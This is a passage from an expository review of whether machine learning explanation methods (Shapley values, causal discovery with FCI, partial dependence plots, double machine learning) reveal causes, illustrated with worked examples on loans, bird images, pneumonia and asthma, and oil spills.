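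Sani and colleagues show that computing Shapley values for high-level features instead wouldn't solve the problem if one of those features is missing. Suppose Ŷ is the product of two features that each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that have a correlation of 0.8. The average prediction is then 0.8, and the prediction is 0 when the first feature is 0. In that case, the first feature's Shapley value is −0.4 by their formulas, but an analyst with no record of the second feature would get 0 and conclude that the first didn't matter.

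### Assuming that nothing hidden affects the prediction

Chen and Bhatia also look for causes in past records, but they assume that no hidden variable affects both a feature and the prediction. They prove that a prediction's direct causes are then its *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about it, provided that one of two further assumptions holds:

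- **Canonicity:** some causal graph has exactly the independencies found in the data. It need not be the true graph.
- **Weak faithfulness:** every direct cause stays related to the prediction, whichever other features we hold fixed.

Weak faithfulness makes the search much faster, because the algorithm only has to check each feature's relationship with the prediction. In simulations with 100 variables, searches that relied on both weak faithfulness and canonicity took a few seconds. Searches that relied on canonicity alone took up to half an hour, and their accuracy fell from about 87% to 71% as the graphs became denser.

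A model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads violates both assumptions. Neither flip by itself is related to the output, so a search that begins with single features discards both flips.

If an input is missing, the method can wrongly label a correlated feature a cause. In the simulation without labels for horizontal bars, a triangle is evidence of a missing bar, and stronger evidence when there is no circle. The Markov boundary therefore contains vertical bars, triangles and circles, and under canonicity the method would call all three direct causes. Under weak faithfulness it would keep triangles but drop circles, which are unrelated to Ŷ overall. The records could be used to show that the second answer is wrong, because circles are still related to Ŷ among images with the same triangles and vertical bars. They could not be used to rule out the first answer,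 since a predictive graph with arrows from all three shapes can fit any data. FCI can draw a bidirected edge instead. When the list of inputs is complete, however, Chen and Bhatia's method gives a definite answer where FCI might leave a circle mark.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid the search by explaining a neural network through its actual inputs. They define an input's *average causal effect* at some value as the average output when we set the input to that value, minus the average over all the values we might have chosen. They assume that inputs are correlated only because of hidden common causes, so setting one leaves the others unchanged. This lets them estimate the effect from the averages and covariances of the training data. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* drops this assumption and adds the effects that pass through other inputs.

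One of their experiments shows the benefit of studying the network itself. They trained a network on sequences whose labels depended on the first three numbers, and it reached 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the third number no effect, while a common alternative, Integrated Gradients, gave it some credit. To check, they replaced each number with random noise in a million sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second nine, and the third none. So the third number did not affect the network's predictions, even though the labels depended on it. This check was possible because the numbers were inputs, which they could replace directly, unlike a bird's wing shape.

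### Independence that misleads

FCI assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, and never because two effects cancel out. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio note in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that theorists consider exact cancellation infinitely unlikely, but that approximate cancellation can happen in small samples.

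With predictive models, cancellation can also be deliberate. Suppose a bank scores people by how much they save compared with what is typical for their income. In the loan example, savings B are 0.8 times income A plus noise, so the score would be

Ŷ = B − 0.8A

Each extra unit of income raises savings by 0.8, and the formula subtracts 0.8 again, so income and the score are unrelated overall. FCI therefore deletes the edge between them. Because income is related to savings but not to the score, just as the card offers were related to cards but not to the score, FCI infers that a hidden variable links savings and the score. The model uses both income and savings, but FCI reports neither as a cause. The same could happen with a model trained so that its scores don't vary with age or sex, and an auditor might want to check such a model.

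Features that determine one another cause a similar problem. If Ŷ = 0.8B, the score and savings contain the same information. Income is then unrelated to the score once savings are known, and unrelated to savings once the score is known. FCI could therefore delete both of income's edges, although income affects savings and, through them, the score. Sani and colleagues assume that no such features are present. Categories can violate this assumption, because a bird with a striped back can't also have a solid one. In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026), Salgado and colleagues run the search twice, leaving out a different category each time, and keep only the arrows on which the runs don't conflict.

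Small samples make the independence tests unreliable. To test whether one X-ray finding is related to Ŷ among images that are alike in the other six, FCI may have to divide 239 images into 64 groups. All 119 images without pneumonia fall into the same group, which leaves at most 120 for the other 63 groups. A test with so little data can easily miss a real relationship, and FCI then deletes an edge it should have kept. Resampling shows how much the graph varies by chance, but it can't reveal a false assumption that affects every sample.

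These problems may be common. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, warn that real data often come close to violating faithfulness. They trained a neural network on artificial datasets to estimate the probability of a hidden common cause for each pair of variables. But they acknowledge that this approach has the same limits and that its training data act as prior assumptions about any new dataset.

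### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

Researchers have continued to use FCI for explanation, but not always on predictions. Salgado and colleagues present their method as explaining why models make predictions, but they ran FCI on the recorded outcomes for 891 passengers of the *Titanic* and 768 women tested for diabetes. They found, for example, that sex and ticket class affected survival, and cited agreement with SHAP and a decision tree as support for their results. Because their graphs describe the data, they explain a particular model only if that model relies on the same variables in the same way.

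They also ran FCI under the constraint that the outcome causes none of the features. This assumption always holds for Ŷ but can fail for Y. Diabetes raises blood glucose, so forbidding arrows from diabetes to glucose makes the algorithm get the direction of that effect wrong. Under this constraint, their graph shows high glucose influencing diabetes.

*Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) automates the labelling, the most laborious step. Its system identifies factors in the data, annotates each case and runs FCI on the factors and the outcome. An auditor could replace the outcome with the prediction Ŷ, but she would have to check that the automatic labels meant what she thought they did. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) explains predictions and treats high-level concepts as their indirect causes. It requires a reliable causal graph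 of the concepts in advance, whereas Sani and colleagues try to learn the graph from data.

### What it means to change a wing

An arrow from wing shape to Ŷ means that changing the wing shape would change the prediction. But there are many ways to repaint the pixels of a wing so that it looks pointed instead of rounded, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

Averages give a simple example. Suppose a wing's brightness is the average of two patches, x1 and x2, and Ŷ = 0.6x1 + 0.2x2. Here are three ways to make the wing darker by one unit:

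| Edit | Change in Ŷ |
|---|---|
| Darken both patches by 1 | −0.8 |
| Darken only the first patch by 2 | −1.2 |
| Darken only the second patch by 2 | −0.4 |

"The effect of wing brightness" could be any of these numbers. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves that in linear models, if any edit is allowed, changing an average has a definite effect only when every part has the same effect. If we allow only edits that change every part equally, the effect is always definite, and here it is 0.8 per unit. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that many everyday causal claims are about variables whose effect depends heavily on how someone changes them.

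Other work proposes conditions for an acceptable high-level variable. According to *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), grouping low-level variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) requires that intervening on the low-level variables and then summarizing the result should agree with intervening on the summary. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds variables that meet this kind of requirement by grouping low-level states that have the same effects.

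Sani and colleagues considered a related approach and rejected it. Since Ŷ is a fixed function of the pixels, grouping images by their effect on Ŷ would only group them by prediction. These groups would be well defined, but they wouldn't correspond to anything a person could name, such as a pointed wing.

The two versions of the paper also describe the features differently. In the first, a feature is a function of the pixels, so many different pixel edits could count as changing it. In the 2023 version, the features produce the pixels. Changing wing shape then means changing the bird and photographing it as before, which gives a definite average effect if the process that produces photographs is stable. This account is better, but the labels don't always fit it. One category of bill shape combines daggers, needles and cones, so changing a bill to that category could mean three different changes.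 Wing shape has a "missing" category, and no change to a bird would make its wing shape missing from the records.

Sani and colleagues suggest checking their graphs by altering images realistically and seeing whether the predictions change as expected. One of their examples shows why a single alteration isn't enough. Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun" and the object in a similar photograph of a light-skinned person an "electronic device". When someone crudely recoloured the dark skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggested that skin colour affected the label, but the new label didn't match the one for the light-skinned person's photograph. An auditor with query access should therefore make the same high-level change in several ways. If these alterations lead to different predictions, she can report only a range of effects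 for skin colour or wing shape.

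## When a feature's effect on the prediction is also its effect in the world

Recolouring a hand in a photograph may change what a classifier calls the object in it, but nobody would conclude that the object had changed. This mistake is easier to make with tables of numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists claims from published applied papers, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Attribution scores alone don't support such a claim, but it can be true. Under some conditions, a feature's effect on the prediction Ŷ equals its effect on the outcome Y.

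### One formula with two meanings

A popular chart called a *partial dependence plot* shows the marginal expectation at each value of an input. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula has the same form as Pearl's *backdoor adjustment*, the general version of the formula for smoking, cancer and the gene. If x_S is the value of the feature of interest and X_C stands for all the other inputs, the two formulas are

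partial dependence = Σ f(x_S, x_C) P(x_C)

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x_S, x_C] P(x_C)

where both sums run over the values of X_C. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates E[Y | x_S, x_C]. If the approximation is good, the two sums are nearly equal.

The second formula gives the real effect if the other inputs meet the *backdoor criterion*, which has two parts:

1. None of them is an effect of the feature, direct or indirect.
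2. Together they block every backdoor path, meaning every path between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature.

Including a common cause blocks a path that runs through it. Including a common effect of two variables can open a path between them, as it did when people with the same number of credit cards differed in income depending on whether they had received an offer.

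A model's accuracy on new cases doesn't show whether the backdoor criterion holds. An analyst needs a causal diagram to check that, which is why Zhao and Hastie require knowledge of the subject as well as a good model and a way to plot its effects.

### Adding income to the bank's model

The bank's original model is Ŷ = 0.8B, so the partial dependence plot for savings has a slope of 0.8, although savings have no effect on repayment. The model has no other inputs to block the backdoor path B ← A → Y.

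When the bank also recorded income and refitted the model, savings got a coefficient of zero. To see why, write the new model as Ŷ = aA + bB. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

a + 0.8b = 1

0.8a + b = 0.8

The right-hand sides are the covariances of repayment with income and with savings, and the 0.8 on the left is the covariance of the two inputs. The solution is a = 1 and b = 0. The plot for savings is now flat, which is correct. Income isn't an effect of savings, and it blocks the only backdoor path.

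The slope of 1 for income is also correct, but only because savings don't affect repayment in this world. Savings are an effect of income, so the criterion fails. Suppose savings did help people repay, with Y = 0.6A + 0.5B + U_Y. Least squares would find both coefficients, and the plot for savings would show their total effect, 0.5. The plot for income would show only its direct effect, 0.6. But raising income by one unit would also raise savings by 0.8, so repayment would rise by 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.

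Adding an input can also make a correct estimate of an effect wrong. In the original world, suppose a researcher studying old loans adds each borrower's credit rating from after the loan ended, R = Y + U_R, where U_R and U_Y both have variance 1. The best prediction is now 0.5A + 0.5R. The mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the slope for income is half its true effect, and the slope for R makes it look as if a later rating affects an earlier repayment.

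### Houses, cars and headlines

Zhao and Hastie tried this on records of 506 areas around Boston to find out how air pollution affects home values. They fitted three kinds of model, and the plots suggested that pollution made little difference until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where home values dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding that the other inputs didn't block.

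Zhao and Hastie had to assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs. This is doubtful, because one of those inputs is the share of poorer residents, and pollution may influence who moves to an area. If it does, the plots leave out part of its effect. Zhao and Hastie say these assumptions are only their own judgement.

A feature's total effect can have the opposite sign from its direct effect. In Boston, homes farther from the employment centres were worth more overall. But when researchers varied distance in a random forest and held the other inputs fixed, the predicted value was higher close to the centres. Both results could be right, because living near the centres may be convenient but also bring more crime.

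In the car data that Blöbaum and Shimizu also used, acceleration was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but the partial dependence plots showed only a small effect, and its direction differed among the three models. A causal reading was better supported for 39,797 online news articles, because editors usually choose a title late, so the other recorded variables are unlikely to be effects of it. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles got up to 30% more shares, but the plot showed an increase of at most 10% from the title. But an unrecorded variable, such as how exciting the news was, could still affect both the title and the shares.

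### When a nonzero effect identifies a direct cause

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a nonzero effect in the model means that a feature is a direct cause of Y. This is a weaker question than how large the effect is. To measure a yes-or-no feature's effect in the model, they set the feature to 1 and then to 0 in every case, keep the other inputs as they are, and average the difference in the prediction. This average is the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot.

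Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The records include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of Y.
- Faithfulness holds, as FCI also assumes.
- The model gives the true probability of Y for every combination of inputs.

By the theorem, a feature's average effect is then nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause. An analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another, which helps a biologist who knows that genes affect the production of a protein but not how the genes affect each other.

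Under these conditions, a feature that isn't a direct cause does have an average effect of zero, as the theorem states. But the theorem's other claim, that a direct cause has a nonzero average effect, fails when effects cancel out. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 60% in people without a certain gene, and lowers it from 70% to 30% in people with it. Half of all patients have the gene, and the drug is taken by 80% of patients with the gene and 20% of those without it. All four conditions can hold, and the drug is a direct cause of recovery, but its average effect is zero. The proof assumes that if a feature makes a difference given the other inputs, it also makes a difference on average. An analyst could avoid the problem by looking at the effects in each group separately.

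### What hidden causes do to the result

The records seldom include every relevant variable, so Cheng and colleagues also consider hidden direct causes of Y. They call a recorded feature an *activator* if it affects the hidden cause, and a *proxy* if the hidden cause affects it. They prove that activators and proxies also get nonzero effects, and regard both as suitable substitutes for the hidden cause.

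This is reasonable for an activator, because changing an activator changes the outcome. In the bank's original model, however, savings are only a proxy for income. The slope of 0.8 on savings is a success by the theorem's standard, because it points to income, a real cause of repayment. But the theorem doesn't support giving people savings, which would have no effect on repayment. A nonzero effect can therefore help a researcher find a cause without showing that changing the feature would change the outcome.

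Hidden causes can also produce nonzero effects for features that are neither causes nor substitutes. Suppose half the variance in savings that income doesn't explain comes from lottery winnings, L, and the bank records savings and winnings but not income. The fitted model is about

Ŷ = 0.98B − 0.98L

Subtracting lottery winnings from savings gives a better estimate of the savings that came from income, but winnings then seem to make people worse at repaying. Cheng and colleagues prove that an analyst can catch this kind of mistake, because winnings are unrelated to repayment overall.

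She can't always catch it. Suppose one hidden variable affects both X and M, another affects both M and Y, and M affects Y. X is related to Y whether or not she takes M into account, even though X has no effect on Y. Cheng and colleagues counted two to ten cases of this general kind in each set of 100 random graphs. They conclude that such cases are rare, but real causal graphs may not resemble random ones.

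They tested the theorems on simulated data with 40 to 80 variables and scored how well the features with nonzero effects matched the true direct causes. Without hidden variables, the score was usually 93% or more. With two to six hidden variables that had activators or proxies, the score was between 84% and 99%. When six direct causes were hidden and had neither, it fell to around 70%.

These scores give little information about false positives. Under the paper's formula, a score would exceed 100% whenever the method wrongly flagged a feature. None of the reported averages exceeds 100%, so the score was presumably the share of true causes that the method found. If so, a method that flagged every feature would have scored 100%.

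Cheng and colleagues also generated data from an existing model of car insurance, in which damage to the car, theft and the car's value directly determine the cost of a claim for that car. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which were both 98.6% accurate. For the logistic regression, the six largest effects were all for categories of damage or theft, but car value wasn't in the top ten. For the forest, the severity of the accident and the cost of the other car ranked above theft. Because the two models were equally accurate, only someone who already knew the true causes could use these effects to choose the logistic regression.

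The paper advises against explaining inaccurate models, since low accuracy can mean that causes are missing. But high accuracy is only weak evidence that none are missing. If savings and income had a correlation of 0.99, a model with savings alone would predict repayment almost as well as one with income. The slope for savings would be 0.99, even though their true effect is zero.

### A strong cause that looks unimportant

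The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real cause because a model relies little on it. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) simulated 10,000 cases with nine variables. Raising X by one unit raised Y by 2, entirely through a variable called D, and X and Y had a correlation of 0.92. C affected X, D also affected G, Y affected H, and K affected Y separately.

Vowels trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to predict Y, then measured the importance of each input by its coefficient, its Shapley values or the forest's own importance scores. The table gives the inputs that stood out:

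| Inputs left out | Linear regression and neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | D, K, H | H |
| H | D, K | C, D |
| H and D | X, G | G |
| H, D and G | X, K | No clear pattern |

X appeared unimportant when every input was available, because it adds nothing to the prediction once a model has D. H was almost a copy of Y, so the forest could predict Y with little else. The importance scores for the regression and the network were a fair description of those models, but a researcher using them to look for causes of Y would have discarded X, one of the strongest. In a simpler simulation, where all eight inputs were independent causes of equal strength, every method correctly rated them about equal.

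D, G and H are effects of X, so the backdoor criterion excludes them. The linear regression estimated the full effect of X only after Vowels removed them. The criterion also excludes F, another effect of X, but F did no harm because it was related to Y only through X. D, G and H were the best predictors, so a researcher who didn't know the graph would have no reason to remove them.

Vowels, who admits having used explanation methods for this purpose in earlier research, recommends two alternatives. One is to measure how much information each variable carries about Y by itself. This would pick out X, but also G and H, which have no effect on Y. The other is to search for the causal graph. A standard algorithm recovered most of the graph in this simulation, but it did not determine the direction of some edges and attached F to the wrong variable.

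### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A program that learned simple rules revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This happened because asthmatic patients had received intensive care.

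A logistic regression had learned the same pattern. The most accurate models were neural networks, and although nobody could interpret them, the researchers reasoned that they must have learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they rejected the networks because other patterns of this kind might be hidden in them, perhaps for pregnant women. They chose the logistic regression because they could correct it by changing one weight.

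Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients to fit a more accurate model that people could still read. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care.

Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, calls the extra care a confounder. But asthma led to the care, and the care affected survival, so the care is a step on the path from asthma to survival. This changes what went wrong. Suppose the risks of death were as follows:

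| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 4% |
| Asthma | 20% | 8% |

If everyone with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, the records show a risk of death of 8% with asthma and 10% without. As long as hospitals keep this practice, asthma lowers the risk by two percentage points, so its effect in the model could match its total effect in the world. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the column for ordinary care, in which asthma doubles the risk.

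Caruana (2022) draws a similar distinction in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, arguing that the original model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, while doctors want to know what will happen if that care changes.

Adding care as an input would not solve the problem here, because the records contain no asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. If hospitals also sent the sickest patients to intensive care, the severity of the illness would confound the effect of care on death. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both repairs rely on medical knowledge, and a doctor couldn't work out from these records alone how much to raise the predicted risk.

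### A procedure for learning about the phenomenon

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe how a scientist can use a fitted model to answer a question about the world. In their example, a researcher called Laura wants to know how students' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades. She first fits a straight line, in which one extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in mathematics. She then trains a neural network on all the available features. The network's mean squared error on new students is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, but no single weight corresponds to anything about the students.

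Laura can still get an answer from the network as a whole:

1. **State the question formally.** She wants the average mathematics grade at each Portuguese grade, E[Y | x_p].
2. **Check that a perfect predictor could answer it.** A perfect predictor would give the average mathematics grade for students with any given set of features. Averaging its output over students with the same Portuguese grade would give E[Y | x_p].
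3. **Define the calculation for any model.** It has to be continuous, so that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
4. **Estimate the result from data.** Laura averages the network's predictions at each Portuguese grade. She enlarges the data with copies in which that grade is up to three points higher or lower, because she thinks grades are about that noisy.
5. **Quantify the uncertainty.** She calculates how much the answer might differ from the truth.

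Step 5 has to cover two errors. *Model error* arises because the network isn't the perfect predictor, and *estimation error* because Laura averages over a limited number of records. She can estimate how much each varies by repeating the analysis with retrained networks and different records. She finds a clear relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20). Outside that range she has few students and the uncertainty is large, mostly because of model error.

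Laura's confidence intervals for the combined error assume that the training method is unbiased, meaning that networks trained on many different datasets would be correct on average. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this. The assumption is strong because methods designed for prediction often accept some bias to reduce variance. If the method is biased, retraining the network many times could give similar wrong answers and make her too confident.

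Even without any error, the answer would describe an association, because a perfect predictor depends only on how outcomes are distributed among people with given features. The two worlds described earlier have identical records of savings and repayment, but in one, income causes both, and in the other, savings cause repayment. The perfect predictor is the same in both worlds, so all five steps would give the same answer, although a gift of savings raises repayment only in the second. Similarly, Laura can't find out from her network whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics.

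Freiesleben and colleagues accept that causal assumptions can fill this gap, and cite the link between partial dependence and backdoor adjustment as one example. But they also recommend conditional averages for learning about the world, because marginal ones involve unrealistic cases. This advice fits awkwardly with their example, since the backdoor formula requires a marginal average. When the bank uses Ŷ = A, the conditional average rises by 0.8 for each unit of savings, while the marginal average doesn't rise at all. The conditional average correctly describes how people with more savings differ from others, but the marginal average gives the effect of a gift of savings.

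The unrealistic cases are still a problem. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests how well a simple predictor built from an explanation reproduces the original model. Partial dependence is provably the best choice when the inputs are independent, but SHAP does better when they are dependent. For one support vector machine, the predictor built from partial dependence was far worse than always guessing the model's average output. The researchers dropped that model's dataset from the study, and acknowledge that this removed a clear example of the failure they warn about.

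To block confounding, a researcher has to include variables that are correlated with the feature she is studying. But the stronger the correlation, the fewer real cases she has for some of the combinations of feature and variable values that the backdoor formula needs.

### Machine learning inside causal inference

A researcher can use machine learning as part of a causal analysis instead of interpreting a model built for prediction. Buijsman argues that this can produce scientific explanations, provided that giving a cause counts as explaining. Such an analysis involves finding the causal graph and estimating the strength of its arrows.

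Machine learning is unreliable at finding the causal graph. Buijsman describes a method by Kalainathan and colleagues that trains neural networks to imitate the data under different candidate graphs and keeps the graph that produces the most realistic imitation. In 100 runs on the same data, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It also included the same false arrow in 95 runs, so even a stable result could be wrong.

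The second job is easier once someone has supplied the graph. A technique called *double machine learning* estimates the effect of one variable while accounting for its confounders. For savings and repayment, with income as the confounder, it works like this:

1. Train a model to predict savings from income, and subtract its predictions from actual savings.
2. Train another model to predict repayment from income, and subtract its predictions from actual repayment.
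3. Regress what remains of repayment on what remains of savings, using different records from those used for training.

With perfect predictions, the residual of savings is U_B and the residual of repayment is U_Y. These are independent, so the estimated effect of savings on repayment is zero, which is correct.

Ordinary least squares also gave zero. The advantage appears when the models are imperfect, as most are. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, because this makes predictions more stable in small samples. Suppose the bank adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error it minimises. Its model becomes Ŷ = 0.81A + 0.14B. This is still an excellent predictor, with a mean squared error only about 0.014 above the minimum, but savings now seem to have an effect. If each of the two models in double machine learning has the same penalty, the result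 is much closer to the truth:

| Method | Estimated effect of savings (true effect 0) |
|---|---|
| Least squares, savings only | 0.8 |
| Least squares, savings and income | 0 |
| Penalised regression, savings and income | 0.14 |
| Double machine learning, same penalty | 0.02 |

Income can distort the last estimate only if both models leave some of it in. The penalty leaves 0.07 of income's coefficient in savings and 0.09 in repayment, and the bias depends on the product of these two small numbers. But the method can remove only recorded confounders, so without income data it would do no better than the first row.

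Buijsman's main example is a study of oil spills. Cao and colleagues drew a causal graph and used double machine learning to estimate how chemical dispersants affect the breakdown of oil. Dispersants increased the number and productivity of the cells that break down the oil, which sped up the process. They slowed the breakdown in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. These findings explain what happens to the oil, and we don't need to know why the models made their predictions to understand it.

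One could object that the graph provides the explanation and the models only fill in numbers. Buijsman makes a similar objection about PkANN, a network that predicts how matter is distributed in the universe, with results within 1% of those from physical simulations. Buijsman denies that PkANN explains the distribution, because the causal account comes from the physics. Cao and colleagues also supplied their own causal account, but their models estimated the strength of the causal relations, including how it changes with salt, which is part of the explanation. The explanation still depends on the graph being correct.

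Buijsman is more cautious about ordinary predictive models. He sides with critics of Sullivan's argument that evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon can be enough. Researchers can sometimes extract a small set of structural equations from a large network. In one case, the equations matched the behaviour of a 7-billion-parameter language model in 85% of tests on a simple task about prices. But equations extracted from a pneumonia model would still represent asthma as lowering risk. Buijsman therefore treats extracted equations as candidate explanations that scientists need to test by intervening in the world.

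Recent methods try to build causal knowledge into the explanation. *Causal SHAP* (2025) combines a causal graph of the features with their total effects on the outcome, but it still divides the model's prediction among the features. In one test, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares its explanations with the true effects of interventions in a simulated world. Its other two tests use biological data, for which the researchers had only overall or approximate effects.

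*FADO* estimates how features affect the outcome itself, without explaining a predictive model. Its researchers generate artificial worlds, calculate how much an intervention on each feature would change the outcome, and train a transformer to estimate these effects directly from a table of data. These are the right effects to estimate, but given only the bank's records of savings and repayment, the transformer couldn't distinguish the two possible worlds either, so its estimate would depend on the artificial worlds in its training data.
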